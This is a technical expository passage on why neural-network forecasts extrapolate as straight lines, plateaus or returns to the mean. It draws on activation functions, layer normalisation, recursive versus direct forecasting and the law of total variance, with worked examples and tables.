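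Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when they restricted some training inputs to positive or negative values. However, they tested those networks on inputs of both signs, so the errors include predictions in directions missing from the training data. The experiment does not show how much a one-sided time index harms forecasts of the future.

In networks that do have constants b_i, the position of time zero matters for a different reason. With the normal starting weights described earlier, breakpoints are densest around t = 0, so half of them start inside a window that runs from −1 to 1. If a forecaster enters calendar years from 2000 to 2025 without rescaling, only about two in a million start inside the window, and the network can barely bend its curve there unless training moves the breakpoints a long way.

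Xu and colleagues' theorem covers inputs that move away from the origin. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied an infinitely wide network whose training data lie infinitely far from the origin. Near the origin, the network predicts a quadratic, although in some cases the second-order term vanishes and leaves a line. Kim's case does not arise for a time index that counts up from zero, because the index moves away from the origin. An index that counts down to an event does approach the origin, as does the S-curve example, with its training window from −8 to −4 and forecast for t = 0. However, those distances are modest, and Kim's result is a limit that may describe them poorly.

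### The same data with other activations

If the straight tail comes from the activation function, changing the activation while keeping the data should change the tail. Ziyin and colleagues tested this with one hidden layer of 512 units and four target functions, x, tanh x, sin x and x². They drew the training inputs from −5 to 5 but left out −1 to 1, to test how the networks filled a gap as well. They repeated each fit 21 times. Outside the training range, the ReLU networks' predictions went towards plus or minus infinity, whereas the tanh networks' predictions levelled off at a constant. Which activation looked better therefore depended on the target. A straight tail can follow x for any distance, and a level one suits tanh x, but neither can match sin x or x².

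Many current networks use smoother relatives of ReLU, such as GELU, which is standard in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. GELU multiplies x by Φ(x), the standard normal distribution function used earlier. The result is close to x for large positive x and close to 0 for large negative x. Since a single GELU unit grows on only one side, one might expect a GELU network to diverge on one side and level off on the other.

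Rocha and colleagues trained a network of 64 GELU units on x² between −3 and 3. After training, the 34 units with positive input weights grew as x increased, and the 30 with negative input weights grew as x decreased, so each tail had its own set of active units, as in the ReLU formula. Summing a_i·w_i, the product of each unit's output and input weights, over each group gave slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. The network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, while the true value at both points is 40,000.

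These slopes are somewhat shallower than the parabola's slopes of 6 and −6 at the ends of the window. A GELU unit approaches its straight line gradually, so some units are still curving at the edge of the window, and the network's final slope may differ from its slope there. This can help over a short distance, and between −6 and 6 the GELU network stayed closer to the parabola than the ReLU and sigmoid networks.

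The team then varied the width from 4 to 128 units and trained 15 networks in all. Fourteen had input weights of both signs and diverged on both sides. The remaining network fitted the data worse than the others in its group, and all its input weights ended up positive. Because none of its units grew towards the left, its left tail settled at the constant c.

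## Why other networks flatten out

A forecast can level off because a network's activation functions are bounded, because one of its layers rescales its own outputs, or because an unfamiliar input produces only a weak signal inside the network. These causes flatten the forecast at different levels, and some take much longer than others.

### Saturating activations

A tanh unit only returns values between −1 and 1. When t is large, tanh(w_i t + b_i) is close to 1 if w_i is positive and close to −1 if w_i is negative. A network with one hidden layer of tanh units therefore approaches

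f_∞ = c + Σ a_i·sign(w_i),

where sign(w_i) is 1 for positive weights and −1 for negative ones. In a deeper network, the second layer then receives nearly constant inputs and returns nearly constant outputs, and the same is true of every later layer.

Ziyin and colleagues proved that the output of a tanh network of any fixed depth and width approaches a constant as the input moves away from the origin. They used the same method as for their ReLU theorem, and the proof also works for the sigmoid. The constant depends on the direction in which the input moves, so a network that takes a time index as its input levels off at one value in the distant past and another in the distant future.

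This theorem doesn't determine how quickly the forecast flattens. Dakhmouche and Gorji give a rate for tanh and sigmoid networks with one input and one output. If the training window ends at b, there are positive constants C and κ such that, for large t,

|f(t) − f_∞| ≤ C·e^(−κ(t − b)).

Each first-layer unit computes tanh z, where z grows in proportion to t. The gap between tanh z and its limit is at most 2e^(−2|z|), so it shrinks exponentially as t grows. Each later layer can enlarge this gap by at most a fixed factor, so the gap at the network's output also shrinks exponentially.

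In their main text, Dakhmouche and Gorji say that the network converges to a constant as it approaches the border of the training domain. Their formal result is weaker, because C and κ depend on the weights. If κ is small, the forecast can keep rising for a long time after the training window ends.

A single tanh unit shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the true series is the straight line y = t and the training window runs from 0 to 3. The function 10·tanh(0.1t) stays within 0.09 of the line throughout the window, and so do versions with smaller input weights and correspondingly larger output weights.

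| Network | Largest error from t = 0 to 3 | Forecast for t = 10 | Forecast for t = 30 | Forecast for t = 100 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10·tanh(0.1t) | 0.09 | 7.6 | 9.95 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 25·tanh(0.04t) | 0.014 | 9.5 | 20.8 | 25.0 | 25 |
| 100·tanh(0.01t) | 0.0009 | 9.97 | 29.1 | 76.2 | 100 |

Small input weights delay the plateau. For a single tanh unit, κ is twice the size of the input weight, so the gap to the plateau eventually halves every 3.5 time units in the first network and every 35 in the last. A handful of observations with errors of about 0.1 would not be enough to choose between the three networks.

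In a network with many units, the one with the smallest input weight settles last. The effect of a given weight also depends on the scale used for time. If a forecaster rescales time so the window has length 1, a unit with an input weight of 1 eventually gets about 7.4 times closer to its limit with each further window length. A network whose weights are all at least that large will be nearly flat a few window lengths after the data end.

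### Where the plateau lies

A saturating network can hold the last observed value only if its slope is already close to zero at the end of the window. In the parabola experiment by Rocha and colleagues, the sigmoid network had to match a slope of about 6 at the right-hand edge, so it kept rising past the last value of 9.

Some of the soft steps added by the network's units are only partly complete at the edge of the training window, and they finish in the region without data. Far to the right, the units with positive input weights w_i have added their full heights a_i and the others have dropped to zero, so the output is c plus the sum of those heights. Far to the left, the sum is over the units with negative w_i instead. The two sums involve different units, which is why the network's plateaus were near 20 and 23 even though the parabola is symmetric.

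How much further the output rises depends on its slope at the edge of the training window and how fast that slope fades. If the slope starts at s and shrinks exponentially at a rate κ, the output rises by a further s/κ. For a slope of 6, plateaus of 20 and 23 would correspond to rates of about 0.55 and 0.43. A real network's slope won't follow an exponential exactly, but the calculation shows why the last observation is a poor guide to the plateau. The data determine the slope at the edge of the window fairly well, but they provide little information about how fast it will fade.

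### One bounded layer is enough

*Activation Bottleneck* (Toller, Geiger and Hussain, 2024) proves that a single hidden layer with bounded outputs is enough to bound the whole network's output, even if the other layers don't saturate. The layers after it must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning each can magnify a difference between two inputs by at most some fixed factor. Ordinary linear layers, ReLU and tanh all satisfy this condition.

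If any two outputs of the bounded layer differ by at most R, and the later layers together magnify differences by at most K, then any two outputs of the whole network differ by at most K·R. A straight line eventually leaves any such range, so the network's error in forecasting one grows without limit. This argument holds for any training procedure and any amount of data. It also holds if all the other layers use ReLU, so one tanh layer is enough to remove the endless straight tail of a ReLU network. It does not cover networks with connections that bypass the bounded layer.

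The theorem matters for forecasting because it covers standard LSTMs and GRUs, which are recurrent networks that read a series one value at a time and keep a summary of the past in an internal state. An LSTM's internal memory can grow, but a tanh limits it to between −1 and 1 before the next layer receives it. A GRU's state is a weighted average of values between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. If a final linear layer combines these outputs with weights a_i and a constant c, no forecast can exceed |c| + Σ|a_i| in absolute value.

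Toller and colleagues tested this on 41 points of a straight line from −20 to 20, training only on the points between −10 and 10. They used a feedforward network with one tanh unit followed by one sigmoid unit, an LSTM with ten units and a GRU with ten units. The recurrent networks predicted each value from the previous ten. All three models struggled to follow the line, while versions with linear activations instead of saturating ones followed it easily. The team considered the difference clear enough from the plots and did not calculate errors.

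The experiment supports the theorem less directly than it seems to. The feedforward network with linear activations can only produce a straight line, so its success was almost guaranteed. The theorem also can't explain why the other networks failed such a short distance beyond the training window. The function 100·tanh(0.01t) has a ceiling of 100, but it stays within 0.04 of the line y = t between −10 and 10 and is off by only 0.26 at t = 20. A bounded network could therefore pass this test, but 100 passes through the data did not produce suitable weights.

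### Layer normalisation

ReLU networks can also flatten if they contain layer normalisation. For each input, this operation takes the m outputs of a layer, subtracts their mean and divides the results by their standard deviation. A learned rescaling often follows, which doesn't affect the argument.

Suppose the first layer computes z_i = w_i t + b_i and normalisation comes next. When t is large, the constants b_i hardly matter. The differences between the z_i grow in proportion to t, and so does their standard deviation, so the growth cancels. Each normalised value approaches

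(w_i − w̄)/s_w,

where w̄ and s_w are the mean and standard deviation of the weights w_i. This limit doesn't contain t, so later layers receive almost the same input for every distant time. If normalisation comes after several ReLU layers, their outputs are eventually straight lines in t and the growth cancels in the same way.

The forecast approaches its plateau more slowly than in a tanh network. The influence of the b_i shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, so when t is ten times larger, the forecast is about a tenth as far from its plateau.

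Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analysed this effect in infinitely wide networks, using the neural tangent kernel Θ. In such a network, the trained forecast, averaged over random starting weights, is

f(t) = k(t)ᵀ K⁻¹ y.

Here y is the list of n training values, k(t) is the list of kernel values between t and each training time, and K is the table of kernel values between every pair of training times.

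Without normalisation, the kernel of a ReLU network grows as t moves away from the origin. Ziomek and colleagues proved that there is always a finite training set for which this growth does not cancel, so the forecast is unbounded. With at least one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the kernel value Θ(t, t) stays below a constant for all t, from which they concluded that the forecast is bounded for every training set.

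The bound follows from the kernel formula in a few steps. A kernel value is an inner product of two feature vectors, Θ(t, t′) = ψ(t)·ψ(t′), so the length of ψ(t) is the square root of Θ(t, t), which is at most √C. The forecast can also be written as an inner product,

f(t) = ψ(t)·g, with g = Σ α_i ψ(t_i) and α = K⁻¹y.

The squared length of g is αᵀKα, which equals yᵀK⁻¹y. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K and M is the largest training value in absolute terms, this is at most nM²/λ. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

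|f(t)| ≤ M·√(C·n/λ).

The bound printed in the paper has M under the square root, which can't be right in general. Multiplying every training value by 100 multiplies the forecast by 100 but raises this bound only tenfold.

Even the corrected bound is often too loose to be useful. The eigenvalue λ is close to zero when the kernel barely distinguishes some training inputs, which happens when observations are close together in time. If C were 10,000 times λ, then 100 observations of the S-curve with values up to 100 would give a limit of 100,000. Ziomek and colleagues derived the result for the worst case and note that it may not be tight for typical data.

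### How normalisation compresses the future

A more specific result in the same paper explains why the forecast flattens instead of merely staying within limits. If layer normalisation directly follows the first linear layer, the kernel depends on two times t and t′ only through

S(t, t′) = (t·t′ + σ²) / √((t² + σ²)(t′² + σ²)),

where σ sets the size of the random constants b_i at the start of training. This is the cosine of the angle between the points (t, σ) and (t′, σ), as seen from the origin. The network therefore distinguishes times only by their angles.

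With σ = 1, a training window from −3 to 3 covers about 143 degrees. All times after t = 3 fit into the remaining 18 degrees on that side, and the times between t = 3 and t = 6 cover half of those. As t increases further, its similarity to each training time approaches a constant, and so does the forecast.

Ziomek and colleagues also trained networks of ordinary size on a sine, a straight line and a parabola. Each network had two ReLU layers of 128 units. One version had no normalisation, and the others had it before the first layer, before the last or before both. On all three functions, the average forecast over five runs continued the local trend in the network without normalisation and soon flattened in the others. The position and number of the normalisation layers made little difference. Only the normalised networks therefore failed on the straight line, and Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge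 that continuing a trend is sometimes the right choice.

A bounded forecast can be more accurate than an unbounded one even when neither has the right shape. In another experiment, the team predicted a structural property of proteins from nine physicochemical features. They trained the networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. The normalised networks had an R² of 0.50 on the larger proteins, compared with 0.31 for the plain network. On held-out proteins from the training range, all the networks scored between 0.58 and 0.60. Normalisation made extreme predictions less common, but errors still rose with protein size.

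A simpler argument also gives a ceiling for a finite feedforward network. The squares of m normalised values add up to m, so no value can exceed √m in size. The normalised layer is therefore a bounded layer of the kind Toller and colleagues describe. However, the argument doesn't limit the weights of the layers that follow, so the ceiling could be enormous.

Ziomek and colleagues proved that some networks with layer normalisation have weight settings that minimise the training loss but allow arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. Their guarantee therefore depends on training. It applies because gradient descent from random starting weights leads an infinitely wide network to the kernel solution rather than one of these settings. The guarantee may not hold for a small network or a different training method.

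### Returning to the training average

The plateaus described so far have no particular connection to the average of the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards the best prediction that ignores the input, which they call the optimal constant solution.

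For a network trained with squared error, this is the mean of the training targets. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the frequency of each category in the training data. For a network that predicts both a mean and a spread, it is the overall mean with a wide spread.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on changed inputs, including noisy images, sketches of objects that appeared as photographs in training, and product reviews by different users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions tended to be to the optimal constant solution. The trend held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for all three losses.

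Two of the team's results count against the explanation that unfamiliar inputs simply make all outputs smaller. Networks that predicted a spread predicted a larger one for unfamiliar inputs. In another test, a network looked at a picture and predicted the reward for choosing each of ten labels or for declining to answer. A correct label earned 1, a wrong label cost 4, and declining earned 0. As the team added noise to the pictures, the predicted rewards moved towards their training averages, which were −3.5 for each label and 0 for declining, rather than all moving towards zero.

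### Why the features shrink

To explain this pattern, Kang and colleagues measured the signals inside the networks. A layer receives a list of numbers φ(x), called features, from the layer before, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, and adds constants b. During training, W comes to respond strongly to the few directions in which the training examples' features lie. An unfamiliar input's features lie partly outside these directions, so Wφ(x) is smaller. The signal shrinks further over several layers until the constants dominate the output.

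The team then calculated what the network would output if the signal at one of the last layers were zero. In the networks they examined, this output was close to the optimal constant solution. Measurements on rotated handwritten digits, noisy photographs and a larger network trained on ImageNet were consistent with this account. Smaller networks showed similar patterns whether they used no normalisation, layer normalisation or batch normalisation, which rescales values using averages over many examples. Shrinking features are therefore a cause of flattening separate from layer normalisation.

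The theoretical support is weaker. The theorem covers ReLU networks for two-way classification and shows that the output becomes small if the features of unfamiliar inputs miss a narrow set of directions, but it doesn't prove that the features will miss those directions. Another result links the final constant to the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. That constant matches the optimal one only if those labels occur in similar proportions in the whole training set.

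There are also exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to mislead the network, its features grew and its predictions moved further from the optimal constant solution. In a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, blurring moved predictions towards the average, but adding scattered noisy pixels moved them away from it, to higher ages. The team suggested that the network might have responded to the uneven texture as it would to wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus strengthen a feature that the network learned in training and move the prediction away from the average.

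### Why some distant inputs cause divergence

According to Rocha and colleagues, whether a network returns to the average or continues its last slope indefinitely, as a ReLU network can, depends on the type of output, normalisation and the number of inputs. A classifier usually converts its outputs into probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1. Normalisation layers also impose bounds. With many inputs, the output for an unfamiliar example can depend on little more than the network's constants. A regression network with few inputs and no normalisation lacks these restraints, so its predictions can diverge.

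Evidence from Kang and colleagues suggests that the inputs matter most. Their reward-predicting networks could output any value, and the features also shrank in networks without normalisation. A bounded output or a normalisation layer can prevent divergence, but neither is necessary for predictions to return to the average.

An input can be unfamiliar in its direction or in its size, and the two affect the output differently. If a ReLU network has no constants b_i, doubling every input number exactly doubles the output. With constants, this is approximately true once the inputs are large. A familiar pattern at a much greater size therefore produces a stronger signal, while a pattern in a new direction can produce a weaker one.

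Images mainly vary in direction, because pixel values have a fixed range. Rotating a digit, for example, changes the pattern without making the numbers much larger. The theorem by Kang and colleagues also covers only inputs of length at most 1, so it does not describe inputs that move ever further from the origin. Ziomek and colleagues offer a compatible explanation based on the kernel. When a network has very many inputs, most pairs of training examples are nearly at right angles, so the conditions for their divergence result rarely hold. Unfamiliar examples can also lie at moderate distances, where the kernel is still roughly constant.

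A time index, by contrast, gets larger after the training window but keeps the same direction, so there is no new direction in which the signal could fade. This mechanism therefore would not bring a time-index ReLU network back to the training mean, which is 11.5 for the S-curve observed from t = −6 to 0. A lagged-window network can receive recent values that are unusually large, unusually arranged or both, so its forecasts may or may not return towards the mean. Minimising the loss can also move such a network's forecasts towards an average when past values are poor predictors of the next one, even if its features do not shrink.

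### When a plateau is right

A plateau can be the correct forecast if the true series also levels off. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target well when the training range was wide enough, but failed on their other targets. They trained on inputs from −100 to 100 and tested up to 200 in either direction. Since tanh x is within 0.5% of its limits once |x| exceeds 3, about 97% of the training range for a single input was already flat. The training data covered both plateaus, so the network only needed to continue them.

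Dakhmouche and Gorji found a similar contrast with a sigmoid network of three layers of 16 units. Its mean squared error outside the training range was 0.0018 for a tanh target and 1.172 for a sine. The network's tendency to flatten made it look accurate on the tanh but worse on the sine than predicting zero everywhere, which would have given an error of at most 1 because the sine stays between -1 and 1.

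The S-curve shows how this depends on where the training window ends. The table's values follow from the earlier rule for the remaining rise, s/κ, if the network exactly matches the curve's value and slope there. The true plateau is 100.

| Window ends at | Last value | Plateau if κ = 2 | Plateau if κ = 1 | Plateau if κ = 0.5 | Plateau if κ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = −2 | 11.9 | 17.2 | 22.4 | 32.9 | 53.9 |
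| t = 0 | 50.0 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 150.0 |
| t = 4 | 98.2 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 101.7 | 105.3 |

When the window ends at t = 4, every rate gives a reasonable answer, because the series changes little after that. When it ends at t = 0, a rate of 0.5 gives exactly the right plateau, but only by coincidence. Under the same assumption, the forecast for t = 4 would be about 93. A forecaster could easily take this as evidence that the network had learned the process. A network with a rate of 0.25 would match the same last value and slope but would eventually predict 150.

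Even with an activation of the right shape, the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Between t = −8 and −4, single sigmoid units with ceilings of 50, 100 and 200 can all stay within 2% of the S-curve.

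## Forecasting from recent values and the drift to an average

A time-index network's forecast follows the network's tail, but a recursive forecast from past values applies the network again at every step. This can turn a straight tail into exponential growth, or move the forecast to a value far from the last observation.

### Repeating a one-step rule

Suppose a network receives only the latest value x and returns a prediction g(x) for the next one. Its recursive forecast is g(x) one step ahead, g(g(x)) two steps ahead, and so on. If some value x* satisfies g(x*) = x*, a forecast that reaches x* stays there, and x* is called a fixed point. Close to a fixed point, g is nearly a straight line, so

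g(x) − x* ≈ g′(x*)·(x − x*).

Near x*, each step multiplies a forecast's distance from x* by about g′(x*), so forecasts there settle at x* if |g′(x*)| is below 1 and move away if it is above 1.

The exact one-step rule for the S-curve, 100·e·y/(100 + (e − 1)·y), has fixed points at 0 and 100. Its slope is e (about 2.72) at 0 and 1/e (about 0.37) at 100, so a recursive forecast with this rule moves away from 0 and settles at the correct ceiling of 100.

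Suppose the training window ends at t = 0, and a ReLU network fits the last two training pairs, (11.9, 26.9) and (26.9, 50), exactly and continues along the straight line through them, which has a slope of 1.54. The network's recursive forecast starts from an input of 50.

| Time | True value | Time-index network, last slope continued | Lagged network, last slope continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 73.1 | 75.0 | 85.7 |
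| t = 2 | 88.1 | 100.0 | 140.7 |
| t = 3 | 95.3 | 125.0 | 225.6 |
| t = 4 | 98.2 | 150.0 | 356.6 |

Both networks have straight tails, but repeatedly applying a line with a slope above 1 produces exponential growth. If the window ends at t = 4 instead, the same construction gives a slope of 0.41 and a fixed point of 100.2. The lagged forecast then stays close to the true ceiling, while the time-index network's line keeps rising.

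When the network takes several past values as inputs, a matrix of derivatives replaces the single slope, and a forecast settles near a fixed point if all the matrix's eigenvalues have magnitude less than 1.

Thielbar and Dickey (2011), in *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, analyse the repeated map for networks that combine bounded units with a direct linear connection from the input:

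g(x) = α + ρx + Σ λ_i σ(γ_i(x − c_i)).

The term ρx bypasses the bounded units, so a single output can be arbitrarily large. If ρ is between 0 and 1 and |σ| never exceeds 1, applying the map repeatedly still brings the forecast between (α − Σ|λ_i|)/(1 − ρ) and (α + Σ|λ_i|)/(1 − ρ). If ρ is above 1, the linear term eventually dominates the bounded ones and the forecast grows without bound.

A bounded map can also have several values at which forecasts settle. For example, g(x) = 2·tanh x has fixed points at 0 and about ±1.92. Forecasts move away from 0, where the slope is 2, and toward ±1.92, where the slope is about 0.17. A forecast starting at 0.1 climbs to 1.92, while one starting at −0.1 falls to −1.92, so a small measurement error near zero can determine the long-run forecast.

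Training data may contain little information about the other fixed points. Thielbar and Dickey simulated series from a network with one tanh unit and one past value as input. When the series stayed near one fixed point, away from the centre of the tanh, the relation between successive values was almost linear, so the data provided little information for estimating the nonlinear part. Fitting often failed to converge even when it started from the true parameters.

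### How the forecast for a plateau can fall

The simplest rule with a fixed point is the linear autoregression

g(x) = μ + φ(x − μ).

Each step multiplies the distance from μ by φ, so the forecast h steps after the last value x_T is μ + φ^h(x_T − μ). With μ = 50, φ = 0.9 and x_T = 98, the forecast is 66.7 after 10 steps and 52.0 after 30. The forecast's distance from 50 halves about every 6.6 steps, even if the series has reached a plateau at 98.

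The predicted fall is correct if the series has always fluctuated around 50 and lower values have usually followed high ones, but wrong if the series has climbed to a new level and stayed there. With a single past value as input, the rule returns the same forecast in both cases. A network with a longer input could distinguish a brief peak from a plateau, but only if its training data included plateaus. Some pretrained forecasting models also predict declines from a plateau, as the next section describes.

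The forecast settles at a value resembling the optimal constant solution. Repeatedly applying a well-fitted one-step rule is enough to produce this, even if no internal signal fades.

Small errors in φ matter a great deal over long horizons. The table keeps μ = 50 and x_T = 98.

| φ | 1 step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 93.2 | 66.7 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.99 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 85.5 | 67.6 |
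| 1.00 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| 1.01 | 98.5 | 103.0 | 114.7 | 179.8 |

The forecasts for φ = 0.99 and φ = 1.01 differ by less than 1 after one step and by more than 110 after a hundred. One-step validation error would hardly distinguish the two. In short series, least squares also tends to underestimate φ when the true value is close to 1, so the forecast is more likely to show a false return to the average.

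### Explosive forecasts of economic series

Explosive forecasts also occur with real data. Teräsvirta, van Dijk and Medeiros (2005), in *Linear models, smooth transition autoregressions, and neural networks*, forecast 47 monthly macroeconomic series from the G7 countries. Thielbar and Dickey recount that the study's autoregressive networks tended to give explosive forecasts when estimated without constraints. Removing the worst cases took hand-tuning or a filter applied after estimation. At long horizons, networks fitted with Bayesian regularisation, which discourages large weights, forecast more accurately than networks built up unit by unit.

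Kock and Teräsvirta (2011), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Variables using Neural Network Models*, measured how extreme such forecasts can be. They forecast consumer prices and unemployment in eleven countries up to a year ahead, using networks with linear terms and one hidden layer of sigmoid units. Several automatic procedures chose the units from a pool of 600.

They compared recursive forecasts with direct forecasts, which use a separate model for each horizon and never feed a prediction back in as input. They also tried "insanity filters". One filter checks whether the predicted change exceeds the largest change over the same number of months in the estimation period. If so, it substitutes a linear autoregression's forecast.

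The table gives results for consumer prices. The models were fitted to monthly or longer changes in the logarithm of the price index. The networks are those chosen by Autometrics, the procedure that produced the largest explosions. Each number is the root mean square error divided by that of a recursive linear autoregression, averaged over countries.

| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
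|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive network, unfiltered | 258 | 2 billion | 6 billion | 10 billion |
| Direct network, unfiltered | 258 | 2,464 | 1,869 | 20 |
| Recursive network, filtered | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| Direct network, filtered | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Direct linear autoregression | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Feedback made the networks' errors far worse, but they were already 258 times the benchmark's at one month, before either method had fed any forecasts back. Kock and Teräsvirta traced the problem to pairs of strongly correlated units with large coefficients of opposite sign. Suppose two units have coefficients of 10,000 and −10,000. If their outputs differ by 0.0001 throughout the training data, together they add 1 to the forecast. If a new input makes the outputs differ by 0.01, they add 100. Sigmoid units are bounded, but with coefficients this large, the bound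 on the forecast is too loose to be useful.

The filter removed the explosions, but the filtered direct network was still less accurate than the direct linear autoregression at every horizon. When the study's best procedure worked on price levels instead of changes, its direct networks did somewhat better than direct linear models, with a 12-month ratio of 0.69 compared with 0.78.

### Recursive or direct?

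Direct forecasts were generally better for consumer prices, but not for unemployment. Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, explain such differences by splitting the expected squared error at horizon h into three parts:

MSE_h = N_h + B_h + V_h.

The noise N_h is the variance of the outcome around the best possible forecast, and it limits the accuracy of every method. The squared bias B_h measures how far the fitted forecast, averaged over possible training sets, is from that best forecast. The estimation variance V_h measures how much the fitted forecast changes from one training set to another.

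A recursive method estimates one rule from all consecutive pairs, which can keep V_h low if the rule is simple and stable. But any bias in the rule enters the forecast again at every step. A direct method avoids this repeated bias, but it has to estimate a separate model for each horizon, each from noisier and slightly fewer examples. Some networks avoid feedback by predicting all horizons at once, while still sharing most of their weights between horizons.

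A recursive forecast can be biased even when the one-step rule g is exact, because the average of g(x) over several possible inputs generally differs from g at the average input. For the S-curve's rule, an input of 50 gives 73.1. If the input is equally likely to be 30 or 70, the outputs are 53.8 and 86.4, which average 70.1, so a recursive forecast that feeds back 50 would be 3 too high on average. Kock and Teräsvirta avoided this bias by averaging over many simulated paths with random errors.

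In simulations by Wolff and colleagues, direct forecasts of a linear autoregressive process had almost no bias but a high estimation variance. At the highest noise level, the recursive method had the lowest total error on this process. On two nonlinear processes, the team's own method did best. It uses a single network that takes the horizon as an input and returns the forecast for that horizon.

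The team then compared the methods on 16 datasets from forecasting competitions, using four kinds of network. Their method beat recursion in 58 of the 64 combinations, with an average improvement of 19%. On hourly data with a 48-step horizon, the LSTM's error, as a fraction of the error from repeating the last value, was 0.68 with recursion, 0.39 with direct forecasts and 0.17 with their method. On one set of quarterly series, however, recursion was the LSTM's best option, with a relative error of 0.92 compared with 0.96 for direct forecasts.

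Kock and Teräsvirta simulated a case in which recursion has the advantage. They generated series from a nonlinear model of sunspot numbers and included the true one-step terms among the candidates. After filtering, the networks chosen by Autometrics had a five-year error 3% above the true model's when they forecast recursively and 25% above it when they forecast directly. The direct models could not use values from the intervening years, so none could match the true process exactly.

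These comparisons mostly concern series that stay within a familiar range, but direct forecasting has another weakness on a series that keeps rising. For the S-curve observed up to t = 0, a direct model for four steps ahead is trained on pairs of y(t) and y(t + 4). The last such pair is (1.8, 50), so the largest training input is 1.8, but the forecast requires an input of 50. A ReLU network that continued the line through the last two pairs would predict about 1,036 for t = 4. The recursive version predicted 357, and the true value is 98.2. Direct forecasting therefore still requires extrapolation even though it doesn't feed predictions back into the model, and the gap between the training inputs and the forecast's input grows with the horizon.

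### Why squared error favours an average

Direct forecasts can drift to an average too, because training on squared error rewards it. Let X be the recent values and Y the outcome to predict. The same X may precede different outcomes, so write m(X) = E[Y | X] for their average, the conditional mean. If the forecast is a, the expected squared error given X is

E[(Y − a)² | X] = Var(Y | X) + (m(X) − a)².

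The expected squared error of a forecast a, given the recent values X, is the variance of the outcome given X plus the squared difference between a and the conditional mean m(X). The forecast affects only the second term, which is zero when a = m(X). If a series is equally likely to rise to 100 or fall to 0, the best forecast under squared error is 50, a value that will never occur.

To see how this affects variation, write the outcome as Y = m(X) + r, where r is the part that X does not predict. Given any X, the average of r is zero, so r is uncorrelated with m(X) and their variances add up:

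Var(Y) = Var(m(X)) + E[Var(Y | X)].

This is the law of total variance. The left-hand side is the spread of the outcomes over many starting dates, and the first term on the right is the spread of the ideal forecasts. The ideal forecasts therefore vary less than the outcomes whenever the past leaves any uncertainty about the outcome. As the horizon grows, this uncertainty usually makes up more of the total spread, so forecasts from different starting dates move closer together.

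Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Expectations vs. Realities*, call the uncertain share of the variance the conditional uncertainty gap:

Gap_h = E[Var(Y_h | X)] / Var(Y_h).

For a stationary autoregression with φ = 0.9, the ideal forecast h steps ahead is μ + φ^h(x_T − μ). Its variance is φ^(2h) times that of the series, so it falls short by a fraction 1 − φ^(2h), which is 0.19 after one step, 0.88 after 10 and 0.998 after 30. If the series has a standard deviation of 20, the standard deviation of the ideal forecasts is about 7 after 10 steps and less than 1 after 30. A direct model trained on enough data would learn the same formula as the recursive one, and its forecasts would return to μ just as quickly.

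### Accuracy or realistic variation

Green and colleagues proved that when the gap is above zero, no deterministic forecast can both minimise squared error and match the distribution of real outcomes. A deterministic forecast always returns the same value for the same history. Only the conditional mean minimises squared error, and by the law of total variance it varies less than the outcomes do, so its distribution must differ from theirs.

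The theorem is about the distributions of forecasts and outcomes pooled over many starting dates. Matching these distributions is a weak test, because a method can pass even if its individual forecasts don't suit the histories they were made from. In the autoregression above, repeating the last value matches the distribution exactly, since past and future values have the same distribution. But 10 steps ahead, its mean squared error is 48% higher than the lowest achievable.

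The team first tested the trade-off on the Mackey–Glass system, a standard source of irregular simulated series, with added noise. They measured the gap by simulating 1,000 continuations of each history. In one setting, the gap was 0.05 at 20 steps, 0.57 at 100 and 0.87 at 200. At 20 steps, the methods that forecast accurately also matched the distribution well. At longer horizons, the most accurate methods produced forecasts that varied too little, and methods with more realistic variation had larger errors.

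The next test used nine real benchmarks on subjects such as energy, traffic, weather and exchange rates, with seven series from each and forecasts at every horizon from 1 to 200. Networks and other models that forecast all horizons at once had the lowest squared error in 60% of cases, compared with 19% for recursive models. Random samples from a probabilistic model matched the distribution best in 49% of cases, and recursive forecasts did so in 39%.

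Recursive forecasts may vary more because they reproduce the series' dynamics or because their errors accumulate, and comparing overall distributions cannot fully separate these causes. The team recommends keeping squared error as the main criterion and using the distribution only to choose between models with similar errors. Among alternatives within 5% of the lowest squared error, the median improvement in the match between distributions was 17.3%. In the median benchmark, only about 31% of cases offered an improvement larger than the accompanying loss of accuracy.

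### When a flat forecast is justified

A flat forecast can be the best one possible, even though it can look like a failure next to a jagged series. If the values are independent noise around a mean of 50, the conditional mean is 50 at every horizon. In a random walk without drift, each value equals the previous one plus a random step with mean zero, so the conditional mean at every horizon is the last observed value. If the steps have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error after 100 steps is 10, but no other forecast based on the past has a lower expected squared error.

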